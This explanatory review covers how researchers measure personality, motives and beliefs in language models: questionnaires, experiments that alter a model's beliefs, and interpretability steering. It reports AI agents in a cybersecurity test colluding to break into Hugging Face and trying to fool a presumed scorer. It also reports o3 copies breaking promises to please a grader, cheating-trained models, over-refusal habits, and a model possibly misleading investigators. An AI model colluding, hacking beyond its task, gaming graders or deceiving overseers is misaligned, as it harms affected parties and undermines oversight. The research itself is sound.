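The overall scores seem to measure skill more than character. GPT-5 scored highest, at 6.7, and the older Llama 3.2 90B scored 5.1. All four models that judged the stories, including GPT-5, had also written stories for the study. On a set of human-scored stories, the judges' ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.68 with those of experts, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out that the judges prefer stories like their own.

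Kundu and Goswami (2025) came slightly closer to motives in an earlier study, *AI Through the Human Lens*. They had GPT-4o and QvQ 72B write stories about 30 pictures and scored the stories on the same scale. They also had another model comment on the "motivational drives" in the stories, but did not turn these comments into scores.

McClelland's themes would be easy to count in such stories, but the counts would be hard to interpret. Language models are trained on a great many novels, so a model may write well about power without being motivated to gain it, just as a novelist can. In people, the method earned some trust because the stories predicted real outcomes, such as promotion years later. An equivalent test for models would be whether those that write the most about power also do the most to gain influence when they work as agents.

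### Working out what a group of agents wanted

Investigators can also start from what agents did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

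METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, but within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to continue. But they believed that the scorer would also read their records and fail any agent that had got the answer in the wrong way. They put most of their joint effort into fooling this check, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues about it.

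OpenAI had never set up such a check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. If they had known there was no check, the same motive would probably have led to quick and fairly ordinary cheating. Their false belief helps to explain why hundreds of agents spent days on something much worse.

A wish to pass their own tests doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gathered information for the others at the risk of failing their own tests. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their "peers", although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Others were more careful about their own interests. One agent prepared a risky experiment, then called it off because it judged that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents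 had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

These agents were persistent, well organised and helpful to one another, which in a person would suggest conscientiousness and agreeableness. Nobody gave them a Big Five questionnaire, but the resulting trait profile could easily have made them look like good colleagues.

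METR's conclusion about the motive depends on records so long that METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the agents' point of view, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The observation that the agents kept going when they already had the answers is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on taking their written reasoning at face value.

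What models write about themselves can also hint at a motive. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* points to evidence that models sometimes consider how their current behaviour will affect later versions of the model, and in some cases describe those versions as their future selves. In a person, this would suggest a wish to control what they become, but a model's words alone show only that the idea came up, not that the model would have acted differently without it.

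A model's beliefs can be hard to infer from its reasoning. OpenAI found that late in one kind of training, some models reasoned so elaborately about their situation that researchers struggled to tell whether the models believed they were in training.

### Changing a belief to reveal a motive

If a model is trying to please whoever scores its work, changing what it believes about the scorer should change what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to study saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automatic grader scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards. Both motives lead to the same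 behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things.

The experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers make two copies of the same model.
2. They train one copy on invented documents which imply that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They train the other copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

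A model that follows its developers should keep its promise more often when it thinks the leadership prefers honesty, while one that follows the grader should keep it less often. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Point in o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions followed the grader, the late one much more strongly. Anyone who tested only one of the late copies would have called it very dishonest or fairly trustworthy, depending on the copy. The two copies started out identical and differed only in what they had learned from the documents.

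A simple model helps to separate the motive from the belief. Let *b* be +1 for a copy that believes the grader rewards finishing the task, and −1 for one that believes it rewards honesty. Let *m* be the strength of the motive to please the grader, and let *c* stand for everything else that affects the decision. If *p* is the probability of breaking the promise, then:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *c* + *m*·*b*

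The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Subtracting one copy's equation from the other's removes *c* and leaves 2*m*. This gives *m* ≈ 2.1 for the late version and *m* ≈ 0.37 for the early one. If *m* were zero, the belief would make no difference, and the motive would make no difference without a belief about the grader (*b* = 0).

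The data determine only the product of *m* and *b*, so the late version may have had a stronger motive, or may have absorbed the documents more thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. Across 14 coding tests, they taught models about harmless differences in taste, such as a preference for double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the effect changed comparatively little or not at all. If later versions had simply learned more from documents, these effects should have grown too.

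The researchers could have just stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. When they tried it with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user's way. That choice could come from loyalty to the user or from a guess about what the real grader wanted.

Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its motive to score highly. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, changing the model's belief about what the grader prefers shifted its behaviour towards that preference by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that had learned to cheat on tests for a higher score, the shift was 86 points. This motive explains cheating more usefully than a dark trait would, because it also predicts that the model will behave well when it believes good behaviour scores highly.

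The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a model that the public has used. The method also doesn't show why a model wants to please the grader. It might value the approval for its own sake, or it might be trying to avoid changes to some other goal. Højmark and colleagues note that both kinds of model would behave alike under supervision. The two kinds could behave very differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

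The experiment did not include a Big Five measure either, so nobody can calculate incremental validity from it. But a single trait score probably could not have predicted both 87% and 9% for copies of the same model, unless the documents had also changed the score.

### General beliefs about the world

Beliefs about a grader are very specific, but psychologists also study general beliefs about the world, called *primal world beliefs*, such as whether it is good, safe, enticing or alive (in the sense of having a purpose). Someone who thinks the world is dangerous might well lock the door sooner than an equally anxious person who thinks the world is safe.

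*Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (Joshi, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used these beliefs in a task where models predicted real people's answers. For each person, the model received some demographic facts and eight earlier answers or film ratings. It wrote a possible reason for each of the eight, using a given psychological theory, and then predicted new answers or ratings. For example, it might explain that someone dislikes their job because they see the world as full of things to explore. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's predictions that were correct.

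| Reasons written in terms of | Opinion questions | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 49.6 | 34.8 |
| No particular theory | 53.7 | 24.8 |
| The Big Five | 53.6 | 35.8 |
| Schwartz's values | 53.5 | 39.9 |
| Primal world beliefs | 54.4 | 38.0 |

World beliefs did slightly better than the Big Five on both tasks. On the opinion questions, the lead was only 0.8 points, and reasons that followed no theory did about as well as the Big Five, so most of the gain apparently came from writing down any reason at all. The differences were larger for films, but that test had only 100 people, so each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Combining several theories gave worse results than using one.

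These results concern what GPT-4 knows about people. There is little evidence about models' own general beliefs, and most of it comes from questionnaires. In *Behind the Screen*, Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two questionnaires about conspiracy theories, 100 times each. Both models scored low overall, although GPT-4 tended to agree that institutions withhold information from the public. The scores rose when the researchers assigned the models extreme political views, and the order of the tests also affected the answers. The same problems make Big Five questionnaires hard to trust, so the results are weak evidence of what either model believed.

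Højmark and colleagues suggest their method could be used to study other dispositions, and it might work for world beliefs. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that describe people as mostly trustworthy and another on documents that describe them as mostly out to cheat. Both copies could then negotiate with strangers. If the suspicious copy lied more to protect itself, a general belief would have changed its behaviour while its motives presumably stayed much the same.

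The belief might also have no effect on what the agent does. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between knowing what an action will lead to and using that knowledge when choosing. An agent may be able to explain how a company responds to a break-in, yet give this little weight after hours of trying to get past an obstacle. A questionnaire about its beliefs would not detect this lapse, because the agent's answers would still show that it has the knowledge.

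## Should the dimensions be derived from the models themselves?

The Big Five, the Dark Triad, Schwartz's values and McClelland's motives all describe differences between people, and language models may differ in other ways. Suppose a pharmacy assistant asks two chatbots how the common kinds of mouse poison differ. One refuses because poison is dangerous. The other explains the difference, adds four warnings and offers to write a safety leaflet. A pharmacy choosing between them would care about these habits, but the Big Five Inventory has no items about refusing harmless requests. Some researchers would therefore derive the dimensions from how models differ instead of borrowing constructs from psychology.

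### Why human tests may not transfer

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for deriving the dimensions from the models themselves. Psychologists choose and score test items using data from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the items may work differently outside it. They point out that a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

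A fair comparison between groups requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. In a simple model of one item:

answer = α + λ·ξ + ε

Here ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, α is a constant and ε is noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.6 and λ is 0.8 for people, while α is 3 and λ is 0.2 for language models. An average answer of 3.4 then indicates a trait level of 3.5 in a person but only 2 in a model, so comparing the raw answers would make the two seem alike.

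Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack a personality. They suggest that some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and that some traits worth measuring in models may be meaningless for people. They leave it to others to identify these traits.

Before ChatGPT, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) applied the dictionary method behind the Big Five to voice assistants in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*. They collected adjectives from an online survey, from people who had just used an assistant in the lab, and from 30,000 online reviews. After adding Goldberg's list of human traits and removing synonyms, they had 349 adjectives. 744 people then rated Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant on all of them. Factor analysis gave ten dimensions, which did not correspond to the Big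 Five.

But with 744 raters and only three assistants, most of the differences in the data must have been between raters. The ten dimensions therefore describe how people's impressions of voice assistants vary, which could be quite different from how the assistants themselves differ.

### A questionnaire about chatbot habits

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used many more models and had them describe themselves. He started from 12 kinds of behaviour that AI researchers already knew varied between models, including sycophancy, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He wrote 240 statements about them, such as "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer", for models to rate from 1 to 5. Another 60 items each described a situation and offered four possible responses. Each of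 25 models from 17 developers answered all 300 items 30 times, always in a fresh conversation.

Factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted them best:

- **Responsiveness**: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- **Deference**: staying within the request and withholding one's own judgement.
- **Guardedness**: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
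- **Boldness**: being original, confident and opinionated.
- **Verbosity**: adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

The factors were nearly the same in the first 15 runs and the last 15, with similarity of at least 0.957 out of 1. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor. Leaving out one developer's models at a time usually changed the factors little, but without OpenAI's four models the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.61.

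Contreras also gave the models the Big Five Inventory. The strongest correlation between a new factor and a Big Five trait was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none of the 25 correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. The new factors do not duplicate the Big Five, but 25 models are too few to show that the two sets are unrelated.

### Response bias in the new scales

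Contreras worded about half the statements in reverse to guard against response bias, but the factor analysis undid this precaution. In each of the five final scales, agreeing with any statement moves the score in the same direction, so a tendency to choose high numbers can't cancel out.

A model scores high on responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 statements on that scale. One statement describes treating a user's instructions as a starting point and another describes following them exactly, so a consistent respondent who agreed with one should usually disagree with the other. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49, so its average agreement with the 29 statements was 4.51 out of 5. That looks more like a habit of agreeing than a lack of responsiveness.

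The correlations between the scales also suggest response bias. Disagreeing with items raises scores on both responsiveness and deference, which correlate at 0.43. Agreeing raises scores on boldness, which correlates at −0.63 with responsiveness, and on guardedness, which correlates at −0.64 with deference. These are the three strongest correlations between the scales, and response bias would produce all three signs. The other seven are weak, though, and a general tendency to agree could hardly produce five separate factors. Contreras acknowledges that such a bias may inflate the scales' consistency. It probably explains part of the structure, as it explained most of the differences that Meyer and colleagues found between models on the Big Five.

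### Do the new scales predict behaviour?

Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, four for each factor, to test whether models' behaviour matches their self-reports. In one, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner and asks for thoughts. In another, a novelist wants a realistic scene about getting a fake driving licence. Each model answered every request five times, giving 2,500 replies in total.

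Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged the replies on all five factors, but none judged models from its own developer. Another 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies without knowing how the models had described themselves. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
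| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings. The correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings averaged 0.09, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate correlation on average. Guardedness is the most informative example because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

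Verbosity is a partial exception. People's ratings of it were noisy, with a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.40 to about 0.71. But the uncorrected figure has a range of −0.18 to 0.70, so it could be due to chance. Models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably longer replies (the correlation between score and word count was only 0.12), though they did offer further help somewhat more often (0.35).

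The test may slightly understate how well self-reports of guardedness match people's ratings. People rated guardedness in every reply, including answers about crocodiles and litter boxes, which didn't call for caution. On the four requests meant to test caution, the correlation between self-reports and ratings was 0.35, though still uncertain. But using only those requests also made the correlation for responsiveness negative and left the average across the five factors at about zero.

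These results help to show whether self-report failed earlier because of the construct or the method. Contreras asked about things that chatbots visibly do, and self-report still failed, so changing the construct is not enough if the method stays the same. The constructs themselves may be good, since people and judges could see differences in guardedness that did not show up in the models' answers.

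Part of the problem may be how models respond to rating scales. The 60 situation items covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour as the statements, yet the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Contreras did not report how well the Big Five Inventory predicted the same ratings, so we can't tell whether the new scales did any better.

### When the judges side with the self-reports

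The models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a company that checked its questionnaire only against AI judges would conclude that it worked.

When Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67, so a shared preference for long or neatly formatted answers probably doesn't explain the agreement. He suggests that training may have given models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. General ability could also explain the agreement. More capable models may score higher on responsiveness, because a high score requires rejecting contradictory statements, and judges may also prefer their replies.

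The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), but only as a single test, and it would not survive correction for testing all five factors. Contreras also checked whether one underlying quality could explain all three measures. Let *s*, *h* and *j* be the correlations of that quality with self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings, all positive. Self-reports and people should then correlate at *s*·*h*. Multiplying the other two correlations gives:

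(*s*·*j*)·(*h*·*j*) = *s*·*h*·*j*²

Since *j*² can't exceed 1, this product can't exceed *s*·*h*. The observed product is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, which is above the limit of 0.18. With only 25 models, though, an excess of this size could easily be due to chance. The scores for individual models in the paper's appendix also give a correlation of about 0.24 between self-reports and judges, not 0.53, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

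### Values drawn from what models write

Questionnaires are not the only way to derive dimensions from models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, looked for values in models' writing instead:

1. They used one language model to find statements that express a value in existing collections of model output.
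2. A second model named the values behind the statements. Combining these with a list from an earlier study and removing near-duplicates left 123 values.
3. They had 33 models answer 123 requests for advice under 21 different system prompts. Each pairing of a model and a prompt counted as one respondent, for a total of 693.
4. A third model scored the replies for each value, and a relative of factor analysis grouped the values.

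They found five factors, which they also compared with Schwartz's ten values.

| Factor | Values that belong to it | Strongest correlation with a Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence (0.65) |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security (−0.78) |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security (0.62) |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement (0.66) |
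| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism (0.47) |

The first four dimensions resemble human values. Risk-taking correlates at about 0.6 with both self-direction and stimulation and at −0.72 with conformity, so its opposition to rule-following resembles the conflict between openness to change and conservation on Schwartz's circle. Ye and colleagues see rationality as the main departure from human values.

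Much of this resemblance came from the system prompts. Of the 21 prompts, 19 instructed the model to be an assistant that desires one of the 19 values in the later version of Schwartz's theory, such as "having an exciting life". Differences between the 693 respondents must have come largely from these instructions. The factors may therefore describe how models express assigned values, and the 33 default characters may not differ in the same ways. Rationality is the most interesting factor because none of the prompts instructed the model to be objective or logical.

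Ye and colleagues made the comparison that Contreras left out. They scored models' replies on both their own factors and Schwartz's values, then used each set of scores to predict which of two models was safer. Predictions from their factors were right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four broad groups and 74% for his ten separate values. But the results varied by 9 to 16 points either way, so the advantage could be due to chance. Their factors also fitted new data better than Schwartz's on most measures of fit, though neither system fitted well by the usual standards. So when both sets of constructs are measured the same way, the ones made for models have at most a modest lead.

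### Objections to constructs made for models

A researcher who writes the items decides in advance what the factors can be about. None of Contreras's 12 kinds of behaviour covers cheating on a task, so no cheating factor could emerge, although Gray Swan found that AI agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. Block made the same complaint about the Big Five. Contreras can reply that the analysis did not just reproduce his categories, since the responsiveness factor drew on 11 of the 12. Researchers can also reduce the problem by collecting material more widely, as Völkel and colleagues did with reviews and Ye and colleagues did with models' own writing, but somebody still has to choose the reviews or the prompts.

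Models also change so quickly that a set of factors might be out of date before other researchers have finished checking it. Contreras gave his questionnaire to models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and later that year Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Sühr and colleagues add that it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of a few pretrained models.

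However, a dimension can remain useful after the models that revealed it are replaced. Some future models will presumably still refuse too much or too little, for example. Repeating the analysis is also far easier than with people, because a new model can answer 300 questions in an afternoon. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers can experiment on models directly. A researcher could train copies of one model to be more or less guarded and check whether scores on a guardedness scale change accordingly. A scale that passed this test would not depend on which 25 models were available when its author built it.

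Giving up human constructs would also mean losing comparisons with people, including decades of findings about what agreeable or conscientious people do. For default characters, this loss may be smaller than it seems. Zierahn and colleagues found most of the Big Five traits almost indistinguishable in models, so the tests probably lack the measurement invariance that comparisons require. For assigned personas the loss would be real, because the human scales work fairly well there. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports this evidence and also a call for theories designed for models.

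One compromise is to compare models with characters that people already know. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "emotional" and "logical". They then placed each model on six dimensions derived from human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The closest matches for the proprietary models included Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Such comparisons are easy to understand, but the dimensions describe how fictional characters differ, and the ratings are again self-reports. Prama and colleagues warn against treating these self-reports as neutral measurements because, for example, models that rate themselves as precise still make things up.

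Constructs made for models also lack the Big Five's record of replication by different teams. Contreras's boldness is mostly about unusual wording and firm opinions, while the similar-sounding risk-taking factor of Ye and colleagues is about seeking change and adventure. Nobody has given both measures to the same models.

Deriving the factors from behaviour would probably help. Contreras derived his factors from self-reports and used the rated replies only to test them. Those ratings can't supply a new set of factors, because people and judges scored each reply on just the five he had already found. Researchers would need to have replies rated on dozens of narrower habits, such as whether the model apologised or corrected the user, and then see which habits tend to occur together.

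## How do researchers look for a personality circuit using Big Five labels?

Most of the evidence so far has come from what models write and do. Researchers can also record what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, in far more detail than they can with a person. Several teams have used these recordings to look for the neurons, directions or "circuits" behind personality. Nearly all of them started from the Big Five, using it to choose what to look for and usually also to judge what they found.

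### What there is to find inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, of which Llama 3 8B has 32.

- **Activations** are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each piece of text. Llama 3 8B passes 4,096 of them from one layer to the next. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, or weights, which stay fixed after training.
- **A neuron** is a small unit inside a layer. It adds up the activations that reach it, giving each a different weight, and passes the total through a simple function. Researchers usually count it as active when the result is above zero.
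- **A direction** is a line through the space of possible activations, so it combines many numbers at once. If formality increases steadily along some direction, a researcher can tell how formal a text is from its position on the line. A tool that makes such readings is a probe.
- **Sparse autoencoder features** come from a second network, which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Each item is a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language. A list might have 32,768 features, nearly all of them at zero for any given text.
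- **A subnetwork** is what remains of a model after researchers set many of its weights to zero. The record of which weights to keep is a mask.
- **Steering** means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output. A researcher can add a direction or force some neurons on or off, without any further training.

### What counts as a circuit

In the strict sense, a circuit is a small set of interacting components that carry out a specific function (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026). One well-known circuit lets GPT-2 complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the person who isn't doing the giving. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) recounts how researchers traced this skill to 26 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The heads fall into seven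 groups with different functions.

Researchers usually use activation patching to test whether a component belongs to a circuit. They run the model on two nearly identical inputs, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes.

Other researchers use the word "circuit" more loosely. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses it for any subnetwork responsible for an ability, and papers on personality sometimes use "circuitry" when they have found only a set of neurons. These claims differ in strength. A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a trait, and successful steering shows that changing something inside the model affects its output, but neither shows which parts work together or how.

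In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) give an example of a search for connected parts. They told small models to answer exam questions as different students, such as a "good student" or an "Asian student", changing only one word of the prompt. They then picked questions that a model got right as one student and wrong as another, and copied activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the neurons' output in layers 1–3 or the attention output in layers 9–11 did most to favour the right answer. The early neurons had no direct effect on the answer, but changing them altered how strongly some later attention heads responded to the word for the student's identity, so the two stages were connected. However, "Asian student" is an identity, not a trait, and even models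 answering as a "bad student" were only about 0.3 percentage points less likely to give the right answer than when answering as a "good student".

### The usual recipe

Most searches for Big Five traits follow the same six steps.

| Step | Example | Where the Big Five label enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a trait | Extraversion | The trait is one of the five |
| 2. Write contrasting texts | "You are outgoing" and "You are reserved" | Adjectives, facets or questionnaire items define the contrast |
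| 3. Record activations | The average over each answer, at one layer | It doesn't |
| 4. Find what differs | Subtract one group's average from the other's | The labels "high" and "low" define the groups |
| 5. Intervene | Add the difference to new activations | Only through what step 4 selected |
| 6. Score the output | Give a questionnaire, or have another model rate extraversion | The definition of the trait determines the score |

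For step 4, the simplest method is a difference of means, which *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to define a direction for each Big Five trait:

*v* = (average activation for high-trait texts) − (average activation for low-trait texts)

*u* = *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, and dividing by it gives a direction *u* of length 1.

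Suppose a model had only two numbers in each activation. Two outgoing texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two reserved texts give (0, −1) and (2, −3), which average (1, −2). Subtracting the reserved average from the outgoing average gives *v* = (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing *v* by its length gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

To read extraversion from a new activation of (2, 1), we multiply and add: 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2. The outgoing texts average 4 on this scale and the reserved ones −1, so the new text is slightly nearer the outgoing end. To steer, we add a multiple of *u* to the activation *h*:

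*h*′ = *h* + α·*u*

With α = 3, the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and the reading rises by exactly 3, to 5. It would rise by 3 whatever *u* stood for, so a changed reading right after steering isn't evidence about personality. Researchers have to look at what the model writes afterward.

### Steering with neurons and features

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) began the search for Big Five neurons in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. They used ChatGPT to turn the statements of a 300-item Big Five questionnaire into 180,000 questions about everyday situations. Llama 3 8B answered the questions while playing people high or low in a trait, and the researchers measured the share of tokens for which each neuron was active. They kept every neuron whose share differed by more than 10 percentage points between the high-trait and low-trait answers, which was about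 20,000 neurons for each trait, or some 4% of the neurons in the model.

To make the model more extraverted, researchers turned up the neurons that were more active in extraverted answers and held those that were more active in introverted answers at or below zero. ChatGPT then rated answers to new questions from 1 to 5 for each end of a trait, for a maximum combined score of 10. Across the five traits, steering averaged 9.43, the same as a prompt with a detailed description of the character. A prompt with a single adjective averaged 8.39, and fine-tuning averaged 9.61.

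So these neurons influence the personality a model expresses, and changing them works about as well as a good prompt, though not always better than a poor one. In Mistral 7B, the single-adjective prompt scored 8.46 on agreeableness, while changing the neurons scored 7.43. Deng and colleagues also didn't trace how the neurons affect one another, and 20,000 of them would make an unwieldy circuit.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, needed far fewer parts, only 13 for extraversion, because they worked with sparse autoencoder features. They had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, write about 12,000 status updates using the trait prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues. They subtracted the average activation for low-trait text from the average for high-trait text at layer 19, and found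 the features that differed most. They then used a search to decide how many features to change and by how much. It scored each setting higher for similarity to sample texts for the trait and lower for any drop on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Judges saw pairs of texts, one steered and one not, and said which showed more of the trait. Courtis and Hu counted a result as correct only if the judges picked the steered text more than 80% of the time.

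| Trait | Correct, language models judging (%) | Correct, people judging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94 | 98 |
| Neuroticism | 92 | 95 |
| Agreeableness | 78 | 58 |
| Extraversion | 74 | 65 |
| Openness | 50 | 30 |

The results for conscientiousness and neuroticism are impressive, but steering may have partly changed the topic of the text rather than the personality it expressed. In one conscientious text, the writer compares staring at spreadsheets to therapy. The definition given to the judges mentioned "work-related experiences", so they could rate a text about the office as conscientious even if its author was disorganised. For openness, steering the model down produced text more similar to the high-openness samples than steering it up did.

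### Reading a trait without being able to change it

A neuron can respond to extraversion without influencing how extraverted the output is, just as a thermometer responds to a room's temperature without heating the room.

The clearest example is Harada and Hamada's study of what they call concept neurons. They gave Llama 3 8B the 60 items of a Big Five questionnaire and had it name each item's trait, which tests its knowledge of the scheme. A probe could identify the trait from activations from about a fifth of the way through the model to the last layer. They then ranked neurons by how well each one's activity separated one trait's items from the rest, and forced the top 30% to extreme values.

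Changing neurons in layer 16 alone switched the probe's output to the intended trait in over 80% of cases for some traits, but it almost never changed the model's answer to match. When the researchers changed neurons across the whole model, the answer shifted to the intended trait in at most about half of cases. That meant changing about 138,000 neurons at once, which is hard to describe as locating a trait.

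In December 2025, Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a similar gap with directions. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, with a short explanation for every answer. The answers gave each character five scores, and the explanations served as a description. The model then answered ten unrelated questions in the manner of each description while the researchers recorded its activations. For each trait, they looked for weights *w* that would predict the score *s* from the activation *a*:

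*s* = *w*·*a* + *b* + error

The weights *w* give the direction. The researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different scores. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, so some direction will fit 41 averages perfectly whatever the scores mean. The evidence that the directions relate to personality comes from a separate test, in which they cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait.

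The directions that passed this test came from activations at the last token of the prompt, but they didn't steer the model reliably. Directions from activations averaged over the whole prompt steered it more reliably. The researchers showed the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and had it pick the five that suited it best. As they increased the steering strength, its choices moved step by step from introverted to extraverted. A habit of agreeing can't explain this shift, since the model had to choose between statements. The researchers tried the task only for extraversion.

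Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, give a rough idea of how common the gap is. Their July study used the same 8-billion-parameter model as Courtis and Hu. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. In one pair, a boss is waiting for a project, and the writer either organises the work or puts it off. The researchers kept features that were active for many more reactions of one kind than the other, then steered the model with each one and checked whether the trait changed.

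Three psychologists reviewed 723 candidate features and judged that 138, or 19%, steered the trait. One feature that failed was active in 88% of conscientious reactions and 10% of unconscientious ones, yet turning it up or down barely changed the model's answer. A feature can therefore track a trait without controlling it, so those percentages alone were not enough to call this one a conscientiousness feature.

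### Do the effects hold in other situations?

A component that works in only one kind of text is a poor candidate for a trait. Zhang and colleagues tested one feature for each trait on the TRAIT benchmark, where a model advises users on everyday problems. The table gives the percentage of answers that expressed a high level of each trait.

| Trait | No steering | Steered up | Steered down |
|---|---|---|---|
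| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 | 82.9 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 | 39.7 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 | 10.2 |
| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 | 51.6 |

All five features moved the answers in the intended direction, though the effect on openness was negligible, and at least 94% of answers were still usable. This is good evidence that single features can affect advice across varied situations.

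The simple difference of means did much worse here. Steering towards conscientiousness and steering away from it both lowered the conscientiousness score, to 71.5% and 76.3%. For neuroticism, only 14% and 28% of the answers were usable. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues added the difference at the layer where they had found their feature, which may not be the best layer for a difference of means.

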